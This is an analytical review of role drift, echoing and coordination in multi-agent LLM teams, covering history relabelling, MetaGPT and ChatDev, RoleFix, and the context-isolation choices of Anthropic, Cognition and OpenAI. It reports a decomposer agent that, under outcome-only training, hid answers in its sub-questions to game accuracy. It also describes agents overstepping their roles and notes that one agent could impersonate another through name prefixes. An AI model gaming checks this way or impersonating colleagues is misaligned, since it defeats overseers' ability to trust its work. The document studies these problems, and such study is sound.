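The judge's own verdicts show a smaller improvement, with the echoing rate falling from about 33% to 11% on average across the pairings. The annotators couldn't see those verdicts, but the paper doesn't mention hiding from them which kind of history each conversation used. Annotators who knew might have judged the relabelled conversations more generously.

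The result of zero echoing also covers fewer cases than it seems to. The models ran at temperature 0, which makes a model always choose its most probable next token, so the three conversations for each persona may have been nearly identical. If the 150 conversations for a pairing were independent, finding no echoing would put the pairing's true rate below about 2%, with 95% confidence. If they were effectively 50 conversations repeated three times, the limit would be about 6%. SPASM's released dialogues can run to 50 messages and use more random sampling, and this test covered neither condition.

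### A smaller effect on persona drift

Luo and Laban also used their probe questions to measure how relabelling the history changed the client's persona drift in the three pairings where one model played both agents. The table gives the change in drift, with effect sizes in brackets. An effect size is the difference divided by the typical spread between conversations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

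| Model | Values guiding decisions | Coping with stress | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.024 (0.30) | −0.042 (0.75) | −0.031 (0.55) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.036 (0.41) | −0.031 (0.27) | −0.006 (0.05) |
| Qwen-Plus | −0.032 (0.38) | −0.032 (0.41) | −0.008 (0.11) |

Drift fell in all nine comparisons, and Luo and Laban report that eight of the reductions were statistically significant. The exception was DeepSeek's motivation score (p = 0.46).

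Qwen's motivation result is doubtful too. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001, but with 150 conversations in each condition, a simple two-group comparison would give about 0.34 for an effect size of 0.11. The paper doesn't name its test, and the p-value could be much smaller if the researchers matched conversations by persona or treated every probe as a separate observation. Whatever the p-value, a change of 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 2 has little practical importance.

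The reductions are also reported without starting levels, so it's unclear whether relabelling removed most of the drift or a small part of it. Some of the effect may come from the probing. Each probe includes the conversation history, and a client that misreads it might answer as the listener would. Correct labels could improve that answer without changing the client's messages in the real conversation.

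Luo and Laban didn't test whether relabelling keeps voices distinct, and their prompts do little to create different voices. Every client gets the same instruction to use "vivid but natural emotional language", including clients whose persona has low expressiveness. Both agents must reply in one to three sentences. Luo and Laban also didn't measure whether the relabelled dialogues are more useful, for example as training data.

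### What the ordinary history probably was

The paper doesn't include an example of the input that the relabelled version outperformed. Luo and Laban write that the client in the experiment receives "a standard role-labeled dialogue prefix". Elsewhere, they criticise assembling the history as "a static text buffer", and their appendix discusses a shared transcript in a chat format with fixed roles. The input could therefore have been either a single block of text or a series of chat messages.

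A transcript could use fixed chat labels, with the client always the "user" and the listener always the "assistant". These labels would be correct for the listener's model, but the client's model would see its own messages under "user" and the listener's under "assistant". It would then have to write its next message as the "assistant", even though all the earlier "assistant" messages were the listener's. Robinette and colleagues found that models tend to continue the pattern of their own earlier replies, so the client's model would probably write like a listener.

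The other possibility is a single block of text with a name before each message, such as "Client:" or "Responder:". All the names would be correct, and the model would only have to use its system prompt to identify which one was its own. It is hard to see why this would produce echoing in 82% of conversations.

The baseline probably used fixed chat labels, because Luo and Laban attribute echoing to a conflict between a message's content and its label, and of the two formats, only fixed labels create that conflict. If so, the experiment compares correct labels with reversed ones. A program that keeps a separate, correctly labelled message list for each agent already does what relabelling does, so relabelling should not reduce echoing further. Reversed labels are easy to overlook, though, because the program still runs and the replies are fluent.

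Another run could confirm that the labels caused the echoing. If the labels were reversed for the listener instead of the client, most of the echoing should move to the listener. The published rates can't be used to test this because the yes-or-no verdict doesn't record which agent echoed. They do suggest that the format affects some models more than others. With the same history format, clients on GPT-4o-mini echoed in 67% of conversations on average, compared with 26% for DeepSeek and 20% for Qwen.

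### Echoing when the labels were right

The buyer and seller experiments help test how much wrong labels can explain. Shekkizhar and colleagues write that each agent held "its version of conversation history" and that only messages passed between the two, so there was no shared transcript to feed to the wrong agent.

Other details suggest that the labels in those separate histories were correct. The identity refresh added an agent's role text to the latest "assistant" message in its history, which makes sense only if "assistant" marked the agent's own messages. A Gemini customer agent, while planning its closing message to the hotel, also reasoned that "the user wouldn't care about my utility score", so the hotel's messages had probably arrived under the "user" label. This evidence is strong but indirect, because the study doesn't print a complete input.

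Yet some of these agents echoed in up to 70% of conversations, far too often for judge errors to explain, so agents can echo even when the labels are correct.

The two studies are compatible if wrong labels are one cause among several. In SPASM's conversations, little else pushed the client towards the listener's role. The client's prompt describes it as "a real human" with a personal problem. The listener's prompt forbids structured advice and therapeutic phrases, so a client with correct labels sees few helpful-assistant messages to copy. More things push the hotel customer towards the seller's role, including the seller's vocabulary in its own prompt and its partner's sales talk.

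The label names may contribute even when a program applies them correctly, because an agent playing the customer still writes as the "assistant", and its training has taught it that assistants serve users. Relabelling can't remove this association, because most chat formats offer no other pair of labels. Luo and Laban accept that their method doesn't remove the effects of training and can only reduce the cues that trigger them.

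The studies have no models in common, and they use different judges, so subtracting one set of rates from the other wouldn't show how much echoing comes from labels. A direct test would run the car negotiation with GPT-4o customers, which echoed in 58% of conversations, and change only the history:

| History given to the customer agent | What a change in echoing would show |
|---|---|
| Own messages "assistant", seller's "user" | This is the reference rate |
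| Own messages "user", seller's "assistant" | How much reversed labels add |
| One block of text, with "Buyer:" and "Seller:" before the messages | Whether the word "assistant" contributes |

If the last version produced much less echoing than the reference, developers would have an easy fix that works even when a program's labels are already correct.

### Labelling speakers in a group

With three or more agents, "partner" no longer identifies a speaker. Luo and Laban propose numbering the partners. In this example, agent 1 is a planner, agent 2 a programmer and agent 3 a reviewer:

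| Stored message | Planner's view | Programmer's view | Reviewer's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent 1 requests a login page | self | partner 1 | partner 1 |
| 2. Agent 2 posts the code | partner 2 | self | partner 2 |
| 3. Agent 3 reports a bug | partner 3 | partner 3 | self |
| 4. Agent 2 posts a correction | partner 2 | self | partner 2 |

Each agent keeps the same number in every view. Luo and Laban also mention a simpler version that labels everyone else "other". With that version, the planner would have to guess from the wording who reported the bug. That might be harmless in a discussion among equals, but it's risky when only the reviewer may approve the code.

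Standard chat labels cause the same difficulty, because the planner's and the programmer's messages both reach the reviewer as "user" messages. Developers can add the missing names in several ways:

| Method | What the reviewer's model receives | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Name field | Separate "user" messages, each with the speaker's name in its own field | The software may drop the field before the model reads the text |
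| Prefix | Separate "user" messages that begin with "Planner:" or "Programmer:" | The model may copy the format and write its colleagues' lines as well |
| Merged message | One "user" message with everything since the reviewer's last turn, and a name before each part | The boundaries between speakers are ordinary text that a model can misread |

A name field keeps names out of the message text, but it helps only if the provider supports it and passes the name on to the model. Prefixes work with any model. Merging is useful when a chat format requires "user" and "assistant" messages to alternate, since two colleagues may speak before the reviewer's next turn.

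Prefixes and merged messages also make it easier for one agent to impersonate another. If the programmer's message contains a line that begins "Planner: approved", the reviewer may take it for the planner's decision. The program can reduce this risk by adding the real names itself and removing or escaping any that agents write. It should also delete the reviewer's name from the start of the reviewer's replies, or the reviewer may then write "Programmer:" and answer itself.

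Role names may work better than numbers because a label like "reviewer" shows what the agent is supposed to do, whereas the model has to look up the role of "partner 3" in its instructions. Luo and Laban found their zero echoing rate in two-agent conversations and didn't test groups, so this is only a plausible guess. A group test could give the same team each format in turn and count how often agents write another agent's lines and how often they attribute a statement to the wrong speaker. Misattribution matters even when every agent stays in role, since a planner that mistakes the programmer's statement for the reviewer's approval may release code that nobody has checked.

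Storing who wrote each message lets a developer switch between these formats without changing the saved conversation. Relabelling takes a few lines of code and no extra model calls. The developer can check it by printing the complete input for each agent's second reply and confirming that only that agent's own first message has the "assistant" label.

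## Structured documents and fixed procedures in agent teams

Correct labels help an agent read a conversation but don't limit what it can write next. Some developers instead replace much of the conversation with documents that have set fields. Each agent fills in its document, and a standard operating procedure specifies who receives it. This leaves agents less open chat in which to swap roles or copy each other's style.

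Two systems from 2023 that simulate a software company show the main design choices. The agents in MetaGPT exchange documents, while those in ChatDev talk in pairs, following a fixed schedule.

### One request through MetaGPT

Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, gave five agents a name, a goal and a set of constraints each. In their worked example, a user asks for a Python program for drawing images. The work then passes down the line:

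| Agent | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Product manager | The user's request | A requirements document, with fields for the original request, product goals, user stories, competing products and a pool of requirements |
| Architect | The requirements document | A system design, with fields for the approach, file list, data structures, order of calls and "Anything UNCLEAR" |
| Project manager | The system design | A task list, with a separate task for each code file |
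| Engineer | The tasks, requirements and design | The code |
| Quality assurance engineer | The code | Tests |

The agents publish their documents in a shared message pool, and each subscribes to the kinds it needs. The architect, for example, needs the requirements document but has little use for test reports. An agent starts work only after receiving every document it depends on. The engineer also runs its own code and retries up to three times to fix errors.

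The agents never discuss the request in free conversation. The product manager and architect don't negotiate over features, and an architect with a doubt can record it only in the "Anything UNCLEAR" field. Hong and colleagues wanted to avoid idle chatter, such as two agents asking each other about lunch. The design should also make echoing less likely, because an agent reads finished documents rather than a partner's half of a dialogue.

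The worked example also shows a weakness. The user asked for a drawing program, but the "Original Requirements" field describes a colour meter that shows the colour values under the mouse pointer. The architect designs the colour meter and writes "The requirement is clear to me." The finished program is a drawing app, and its code has a button for choosing colours instead of the screen capture in the design, so the printed documents may come from two different runs. But if the product manager made this mistake, the format wouldn't have caught it, because every field was filled in and an architect that reads only the requirements document has no reason to object.

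### ChatDev's conversations in pairs

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) keeps the conversation between agents but divides it into three phases (design, coding and testing) and five subtasks. Two agents talk in each subtask, one giving instructions and the other proposing solutions. Their system prompts follow CAMEL's because Qian and colleagues expected the same problems with role flips and repeated instructions. A conversation ends after 10 rounds, or earlier if two successive revisions leave the code unchanged.

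Only the agreed solution passes to the next phase. If the chief product officer starts giving orders during the design talks, the programmer won't see that exchange, but it will still receive any decision that the wrong agent made.

ChatDev also deliberately lets the assistant reverse roles and ask the instructor for a missing detail, such as the exact name of a software package, before answering. CAMEL's developers had warned that an assistant that asks questions may end up in charge. ChatDev limits that risk by having the agents deal with one concrete issue at a time. When Qian and colleagues removed the role reversal, the software's quality score fell from 0.395 to 0.309. The score multiplies the three measures of finished software that Zhou and colleagues average. A judge that treated every reversal as a role flip would have counted this useful behaviour as a failure.

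Dividing the conversation did not keep ChatDev's agents to their own jobs. Zhou and colleagues found that, with small models, agents overstepped their roles in more than 40% of cases.

### Software quality without the roles

Both teams ran ablations, tests that remove part of a system to see what it contributes. Hong and colleagues removed agents from MetaGPT on two tasks. They rated the resulting programs from 1 (doesn't work) to 4 (flawless) and counted the corrections a person had to make:

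| Agents | Rating | Corrections | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 1.0 | 10 | $0.92 |
| Engineer and product manager | 2.0 | 6.5 | $1.06 |
| Engineer, product manager and architect | 2.5 | 4.0 | $1.20 |
| Engineer, product manager and project manager | 2.0 | 3.5 | $1.25 |
| All four | 4.0 | 2.5 | $1.39 |

Removing an agent also removes a document and a stage of work. When the engineer worked alone, it had no requirements, design or task list to work from, so its poor result doesn't show that separate roles matter. A single agent that wrote all four documents in turn would have been a better comparison.

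Qian and colleagues deleted the role descriptions from ChatDev's system prompts but kept its conversations. The share of programs that ran fell from 88% to 58%, and the quality score fell from 0.395 to 0.221. Some of the loss probably came from missing advice about the software, since the descriptions contained more than a division of labour. The programmer's description included an instruction to prefer graphical interfaces, and without it the programmer wrote command-line programs. Another described a reviewer who looks carefully for bugs.

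Neither ablation measured whether the agents kept to their roles or showed whether documents work better than dialogue. The direct comparisons conflict, and each team used its own tasks and measures. Hong and colleagues rated MetaGPT's programs at 3.75 and ChatDev's at 2.25 on seven tasks. Qian and colleagues found that 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41% of MetaGPT's. They ran both systems on GPT-3.5, which may be too weak for a procedure built on long documents. In a separate test by Hong and colleagues, MetaGPT's rating was 2.8 with GPT-3.5 and 3.8 with GPT-4.

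### Removing and enforcing roles in a newer team

In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) measured both role adherence and results in teams of three agents. A planner breaks the problem down, an executor solves it and a reviewer checks the answer. In each team, one model plays all three roles. They tested gemma-4, gpt-oss and Llama-3.3 on competition mathematics, and the first two also on college science problems.

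They compared ordinary role prompts with a single generic prompt that asked every agent to continue the work and give its current answer. All three agents gave their own final answers in at most 12% of first passes through the mathematics problems with role prompts, and in at least 84% with the generic prompt. The generic prompt had turned the team into three solvers working in sequence. Compared with role prompts, the accuracy of the team's first submitted answers was the same for gemma-4, about the same for Llama-3.3 and five percentage points higher for gpt-oss.

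The role prompts therefore kept the agents' jobs separate without improving the first answer. Removing the roles hurt ChatDev much more. A mathematics problem already contains what an agent needs to solve it, but a request for software leaves many choices open, and ChatDev's role descriptions settled some of them.

In another version, the message format enforced the roles:

- **The planner** fills in a plan that has no field for an answer.
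- **The executor** receives the problem and the plan, but not the planner's raw text. It returns a derivation and an answer.
- **The reviewer** returns a verdict, the passage at fault and a critique. If it accepts, the program forwards the executor's answer word for word.

No planner stated a final answer in the first pass. However, a model acting as judge still found no real division of labour in 7% to 19% of first passes, depending on the model playing the agents. A planner can do the executor's work inside a valid plan, as in this invented example:

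```
{
  "steps": [
    "Let x be the number of red balls",
    "Solve 3x + 4 = 19, which gives x = 5"
  ]
}
```

The program can check that "steps" is a list and that there is no "answer" field, but these format checks can't detect that the second step leaves nothing to solve.

*Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (2026) describes the same problem in a team where one agent splits a question into sub-questions for another to solve. After training that rewarded only the final result, the first agent put the answers into its sub-questions, and the solver copied them. The first agent still wrote questions and accuracy went up, so a developer who checked only the format and the score would have seen nothing wrong. The paper argues that such gains are fragile because the shortcut may fail with a different solver or unfamiliar questions.

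### What strict formats and approval steps cost

When an agent in the enforced version broke the format, it had to rewrite its message, and after too many failures the run ended. Between 8% and 17% of runs in this version never finished, compared with at most 2.5% in any other version. The weakest model broke the format most often.

These failures cancelled most of the benefit. Compared with ordinary role prompts, enforcement changed final accuracy by −2.25 percentage points for gemma-4, −0.5 for gpt-oss and +1.75 for Llama-3.3, and only the loss for gemma-4 was statistically significant. Accuracy rises for all three models if the unfinished runs are excluded, but that calculation is misleading because users get no answer from those runs.

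When agents wrote in fields in this experiment, the executor also lost access to the shared history, so the results don't show that writing in fields makes agents reason worse. Restoring the history helped gemma-4, mainly because fewer runs failed, but it didn't help gpt-oss. The clearest drawback of fields is that an agent may produce an unusable message. A structured-output mode would prevent some of these failures.

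The order of work can also hurt a team's results. In this team, an answer reached an outside evaluator only if the reviewer approved it. The evaluator had the correct answer and returned a hint when the team's answer was wrong. Reviewers with role prompts often withheld approval, so their teams received fewer hints. When gemma-4's first answer was wrong, the team with roles eventually corrected it in 22% of cases, compared with 61% for the team without roles.

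Yang and colleagues then kept the role prompts but submitted every answer, whatever the reviewer decided. On 400 problems, the correction rate rose from 20% to 61%. The approval rule seems to have caused much of the loss, and the team could drop it while keeping its roles. This was one exploratory run with one model, and few real teams have an evaluator that already has the correct answer. A strict reviewer might be worth having if each outside check were expensive.

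None of these experiments measured voice. MetaGPT's sample documents suggest that a detailed format makes agents in the same role sound alike, because the user stories all begin "As a user, I want". The product manager's text is easy to tell from the engineer's code, but two product managers with very different personas would write nearly the same sentences. That does no harm in software development, but a simulated client needs a free-text field for its actual reply, as in the two-field format that Shekkizhar and colleagues tested.

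### Tool rights and permitted actions

A program can also limit which tools each agent can use. In MetaGPT, the product manager can search the web and the engineer can run code. If a program gives a tool only to certain roles, an agent in another role can't use it, even if it drifts from its role. For example, a code reviewer with read-only access can't edit the programmer's file. But this limit doesn't ensure that the agent reviews the code. It can still put a complete rewrite in its comments, and the programmer may paste that in.

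More recent designs add rules about who may supply information or change a task's status. *BRIDGE* (2026) assigns each required fact to a role that must produce it. Its controller tracks which facts have been supplied and permits a repair, such as asking the responsible role for a missing fact, only if the agent has the necessary capabilities. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives agents a fixed set of message types for delegating work, reporting on it and verifying it. A commitment changes status only after the evidence has been checked, so an engineer agent couldn't close a task just by writing "done".

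Fixed procedures can also get stuck. In a deadlock, agents wait for each other indefinitely, as when the architect waits for the product manager's revision while the product manager waits for the architect's comments. In a livelock, the agents keep exchanging messages but make no progress. *TraceFix* (2026) checks a team's protocol beforehand with TLC, a program that searches the possible sequences of steps for such problems. The checked protocols cut deadlock and livelock from 31.1% to 14.1%. This result measures coordination rather than role separation, since an agent could do a colleague's entire job without blocking anyone.

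### RoleFix and checks on content

Checking whether a message fits its author's role requires reading its content. In *Detecting and Repairing Role Drift in Multi-Agent Collaboration with Lightweight Protocols*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) propose RoleFix, a system that combines required fields with such a check. The paper is a March 2026 preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

Every RoleFix message has to state the agent's role, what it will deliver in that turn and what it needs from the others. A planner working on the drawing program might declare:

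| Field | Planner's entry |
|---|---|
| ROLE | Planner: divides the work into steps |
| COMMITMENT | A list of steps for adding an undo button |
| NEED_FROM_OTHERS | From the coder: the name of the file that contains the canvas |

The commitment makes some errors easier to detect than a declared role alone would. If the planner promised "a working undo button", anyone could see that this didn't match its role before reading the rest of the message.

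Simple rules check that the fields are present, the wording fits the role, and the dependencies are consistent. When the result is uncertain, which happened in 23% of turns, an LLM judge compares the message with the role description. If the system finds drift, it sends the agent an explanation and has it revise the message. After repeated failures, the orchestrator gives the subtask to a more suitable agent and resumes from the last drift-free point.

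To develop the system, Wang and colleagues had two experts label 500 logs from a team with a planner, a coder, a reviewer and a tester, all running on GPT-4. The logs come from 50 tasks with 10 rounds each, so each log appears to cover one round rather than a whole run. The experts used four categories, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.78. The last column gives the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector.

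| Type of drift | Example | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation | A reviewer changes the code | 0.89 |
| Redundant work | The planner and coder write similar design documents | 0.86 |
| Conflicting decisions | The planner chooses Python and the coder uses Java | 0.83 |
| Futile debate | Agents ask for clarification for more than five turns without progress | 0.81 |

Only boundary violations are clearly cases of an agent overstepping its role. Two agents can choose different programming languages, or argue for too long, while each does its own job. A fall in "role drift" here may therefore mostly reflect better coordination.

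Wang and colleagues then tested the system on 100 software tasks and 50 research tasks, again with GPT-4:

| Version | Tasks completed correctly | Turns with drift per task | Subtasks redone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protocol | 52.3% | 18.7 | 34.2% | 28.4 min |
| Required fields only | 61.8% | 12.4 | 25.6% | 24.1 min |
| Fields and detection | 68.5% | 8.9 | 18.3% | 22.7 min |
| Fields, detection and repair | 76.1% | 6.1 | 11.8% | 19.2 min |

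The full system reduced drift by 67%. Half of that reduction came with the required fields alone, before detection or repair was added. The paper describes the three stages' reductions of 33.7%, 28.2% and 31.5% as relative to having no protocol, but each is relative to the stage before. Measured from the original 18.7 turns, the reductions are 34%, 19% and 15%.

These results are impressive if they hold up, but Wang and colleagues don't explain who or what counted the drift. If RoleFix's own detector did, the repair step was rewriting exactly the messages that would otherwise have been counted. The simulated-student experiment had a similar problem, because its monitor had access to the items used to score it.

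The completion rates don't depend on the detector, but none of the four corresponds to a whole number of successes in 150 tasks. Repeated runs could explain the fractions, but the paper doesn't describe any. It also gives no margins of error.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from roles. Asking an agent to state what it will deliver may help it plan, and asking it to reconsider a message may improve the message even if the complaint about its role was wrong. A fair comparison would give the baseline team as many requests to revise, without mentioning roles.

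In the published algorithm, the repair procedure also sends a rewritten message back to the team without checking it again, so if a reviewer responds to the complaint by editing the code again, that edit gets through. The system adds each detected drift to a running count, which it resets only when it reassigns the work. An agent could therefore lose its subtask after three minor slips spread over a long project, although the text of the paper describes a limit of three consecutive turns.

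*ATC* (2026), which checks agents against lists of required and prohibited behaviours, gives older slips less weight. It multiplies each turn's drift score by a factor $\rho$ for every turn that has passed since, then adds up the results. With $\rho = 0.9$, a slip five turns ago counts for about 59% of its original score, so the total gradually falls if the agent returns to its role.

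## Separate contexts and summarised handoffs

Unlike message formats, context isolation restricts what an agent reads. An agent that never reads other agents' messages can't copy their phrasing or continue their work by mistake. It also starts with a short history, so its instructions make up more of its context. Isolation should therefore help if agents lose their roles by imitating each other or because the system prompt loses influence as the context grows. It doesn't change the assistant style that models learn in training, and it may withhold information the agent needs.

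Separating contexts also has limited use in a dialogue. The buyer and seller agents that Shekkizhar and colleagues tested had separate contexts, but each still read every message its partner sent, and many of the buyers echoed the sellers.

### One task with three kinds of history

Suppose a shop owner asks a team of agents for a web page where customers can request refunds, and mentions that sale items can only be exchanged. An analyst reads the shop's 40-page returns policy and finds that customers have 30 days from delivery. A programmer then writes the page, and a reviewer checks it.

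| | Full shared history | Summary only | Shared files, separate histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the programmer sees | The owner's request and all the analyst's searches and messages | "Build a refund page. Customers have 30 days." | A short brief and the locations of the request and the analyst's notes |
| What the reviewer sees | All of that, plus the programmer's reasoning and failed attempts | "Check this refund page for bugs", with the code | A short brief and the locations of the request, the notes and the code |
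| Colleagues' writing it could copy | Every message | A sentence or two, and the code | The notes and the code |
| Main risk | The agent overlooks a detail in a long history | The summary omits a detail | The agent doesn't open a file, or nobody wrote the detail down |

With only the summary, the programmer lacks the rule on sale items and may count the 30 days from the order instead of the delivery. The reviewer can't catch either mistake because it lacks the rules too. MetaGPT's architect had a similar limitation, because it read only the requirements document.

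The full history contains both rules, but the reviewer also reads the programmer's arguments that the code is right and a long record of code edits, which it might continue by editing the code itself. Shared files keep the rules available without that record, if the analyst wrote "from delivery" in the notes and the reviewer opens them.

### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a team of agents that answers questions by searching the web and other sources. A lead agent plans the research and saves the plan outside its context, because the system cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens. It creates subagents, each with its own task and context, which search, judge what they find and report back. The lead agent combines the reports and can start more subagents, and a separate agent adds the citations at the end. In the version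 Anthropic describes, subagents can't coordinate with each other, and the lead agent can't redirect them while they work.

Very little of a subagent's text reaches the lead agent. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a set of notes on the company's advice, a subagent uses tens of thousands of tokens in its work and returns a report of 1,000 to 2,000.

On Anthropic's internal research test, Claude Opus 4 leading a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. Anthropic doesn't publish the underlying scores. One task was to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team divided up the work and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

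The team also did far more work than the single agent, so this result doesn't show that separate contexts are better in themselves. Anthropic reports that agents typically use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. In its analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Separate contexts make it easier to use so many tokens, since a single context would fill up. A fairer test would give one agent as many tokens as the team and let it summarise its own history whenever its context filled.

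Isolation also caused a problem with the division of labour. Early versions of the lead agent wrote briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then investigated the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others did the same research on supply chains in 2025. All three stayed in their roles, but they couldn't see that their work overlapped. To solve this, Anthropic had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task.

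To reduce losses in handoffs, Anthropic suggests that subagents save large results, such as code or reports, in files and give the lead agent only a reference to the files. This is the shared-files arrangement from the refund example. Anthropic compares passing everything through the lead agent to a game of telephone.

### Cognition's argument for sharing everything

Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, had published nearly the opposite advice a day earlier. In *Don’t Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines two subagents building a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. One makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., the other makes a bird that moves nothing like the original, and a third agent has to combine them.

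Copying the user's request into both briefs may not solve this, because the main agent may have learned what the request meant from a long conversation and its own tool use. Yan's first principle is therefore to share an agent's full record, not just individual messages. But two subagents with the same record still can't see each other's choices while working in parallel, so the bird and the background may have clashing styles. Yan's second principle is that every action contains unstated decisions, and conflicting decisions produce bad results.

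The simplest design that follows both principles is a single agent working through the task in order. When the agent's history grows too long, Yan suggests having another model compress it into the key details, events and decisions. Yan calls this "hard to get right", and Cognition trained a smaller model to do it. Even the single-agent design can therefore lose information in summaries, but at least the agent receiving the summary is continuing its own work.

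Yan also gives a real example of a lossy handoff. In 2024, many coding tools had a large model describe an edit and a small model rewrite the file from that description. The small model often made the wrong edit because of slight ambiguities in the description. By 2025, it was more common for one model to decide on the edit and make it.

The article gives no failure rates for any of these designs. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), which introduces a later session with Yan, also compares splitting a task to a game of telephone, so the two companies agree about the danger, but they were mostly describing different work. Subagents can collect search results separately, but pieces of a program have to fit together. Anthropic also considered most coding a poor fit for teams of agents at the time, because it has fewer tasks that can run in parallel.

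Neither company discusses how sharing affects roles. A single agent can't slip into another agent's role, but it also can't provide an independent review. If several agents share full records, as Yan's first principle recommends, each reads as much of the other agents' writing as possible.

### Clean contexts for reviewers, full histories for advisers

Ten months later, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that some teams of agents now worked well at Cognition. In the successful designs, only one agent writes code, while others search, review or advise. Yan still sees little real use of large groups of agents that all write in parallel.

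Devin Review, an agent that checks Devin's code, finds an average of two bugs in each set of proposed changes, and about 58% of them are severe. Cognition found that the review worked best when the two agents shared no context beforehand.

Yan suggests two reasons. A reviewer without the original instructions has to work out what the code does by reading it, so it may question something the programmer accepted, such as an insecure design the user requested. The reviewer also avoids the programmer's long history, in which a model can overlook details. It can do without that history partly because the programmer still has it and uses its knowledge of the user's wishes to decide which reported bugs to fix.

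This is the best practical evidence that isolation can help an agent do its job, because a reviewer's value lies largely in its independence. But Yan gives no bug count for reviewers that shared the programmer's history, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Yan also doesn't say how many of the reported bugs were false alarms.

Cognition reached the opposite conclusion about advisers. In its "smart friend" design, a cheaper model does the work and consults a stronger one about difficult decisions. Cognition gives the adviser a copy of the cheaper model's full context, because an adviser with only part of it may give poor advice. Even the full context can lack an important file that the cheaper model never opened. The adviser then tends to guess at the file's contents, when it should tell the cheaper model to read the file and resend its question.

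Newer models haven't made these handoffs automatic. Cognition also has manager agents that divide large projects among other copies of Devin. The managers wrongly acted as if the other agents had the same information they did, and by default agents didn't pass back messages meant for the rest of the team. Cognition had to work on each problem separately.

### What current tools share by default

The main developers' agent tools now offer both shared and separate histories, but their defaults differ. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the main agent can delegate work to subagents. According to Anthropic's documentation, an ordinary subagent doesn't see the user's conversation or the files the main agent has read. A "fork" is a subagent that inherits the whole conversation. According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, a handoff in the company's toolkit for building agents transfers the conversation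 itself to another agent.

| Arrangement | What the new agent sees at the start | What the previous agent gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code subagent | Its own system prompt, a brief and usually the project's standing instructions | A final report |
| Claude Code fork | The main agent's system prompt and the whole conversation | A final result |
| Claude Code team member | A brief and the project's standing instructions | Messages and a final answer |
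| OpenAI handoff | The whole previous conversation, unless the developer filters it | Nothing, because the new agent takes over |

The main agent's brief has to include any decisions, error messages and file locations that an ordinary subagent needs. Anthropic warns that the brief is all that the main agent passes on.

Users of Claude Code can also choose an output style, which shapes how Claude writes, but the setting doesn't apply to ordinary subagents. They follow their own system prompts, and a subagent whose prompt doesn't mention style will probably write in the model's default manner. Two isolated subagents could therefore sound the same even though neither can copy the other, so each one needs instructions for a distinct voice.

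A fork starts with the main agent's instructions, model and history, so it differs only in its task. Forks suit an adviser better than an independent reviewer. They can also cost less than a new subagent that needs the same background, because they reuse processing already done for the main agent. Claude Code lets Claude start forks on its own by default, so a developer who wants a separate role should define a subagent for it.

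Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature in which agents have separate histories but share a task list and can message each other directly. These messages put some of each agent's writing into its teammates' contexts. Anthropic also warns that the lead agent sometimes starts doing the tasks itself instead of waiting for its teammates, so agents can overstep their roles even with separate histories. Anthropic doesn't report how often this happens. The lead agent knows what the tasks involve because it created them, and it has the tools to do them. Anthropic suggests telling it to wait. Removing its permission to edit files would be a firmer solution.

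OpenAI's default has a different risk. Suppose a triage agent questions a customer, then hands the conversation to a refund agent. The refund agent sees the triage agent's messages in the conversation history, presumably under the same "assistant" label as its own. Models tend to continue the pattern of their earlier replies, so the refund agent might keep asking triage questions in the triage agent's style. The customer may prefer one consistent voice, but would still want the refund agent to process the refund.

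Developers can change this with an input filter, a function that takes the history and returns the version the next agent will read. One ready-made filter removes the tool calls but leaves the previous agent's prose, which is the part a new agent could imitate. To protect the refund agent's role and voice, a developer could instead keep the customer's messages and the tool results, and remove what the triage agent wrote.

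The toolkit can also put the earlier conversation into a single "assistant" message with markers around it. OpenAI's code reference describes this as a summary, but the published code doesn't call a model, so it seems to repackage the conversation instead of condensing it. The new agent would have fewer separate replies to continue, but could still copy their wording.

Isolation is unnecessary if the work doesn't need another agent. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* advises adding one only when the next step needs different instructions, tools or policies.

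### What the comparisons measured

Neither Anthropic nor Cognition reports measuring role adherence or voice. Anthropic's automated judge scored the team's work on answer accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and tool use. The claim that isolation protects roles is therefore an inference from how models use their context.

Ko and Geiping's debates, in which models picked up habits from their opponents, support that inference. An agent that never sees an opponent's text should have no way to pick up those habits. But Robinette and colleagues' findings suggest that an isolated agent can still drift by continuing its own earlier mistakes. Isolation should therefore protect roles best when each agent is new and has a short task. A Claude Code subagent that resumes earlier work keeps its full history, including any out-of-role replies.

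It is also hard to tell how isolation affects results, because isolation changes what each agent knows. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, cite a theorem by Ao and colleagues that if two teams differ in both their organisation and the information available to them, a difference in performance can't be attributed to organisation alone.

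In their own experiment, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compared five ways of coordinating agents, using the same model, tools and prompt template for each. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and forecast the outcomes of 100 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market. No difference between any two designs remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov scored only the forecasts and did not directly compare shared histories with separate ones.

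Yang, Thakur and colleagues came closer to comparing histories directly when they restored the executor's access to the shared history, but their accuracy results don't show whether the executor kept to its job.

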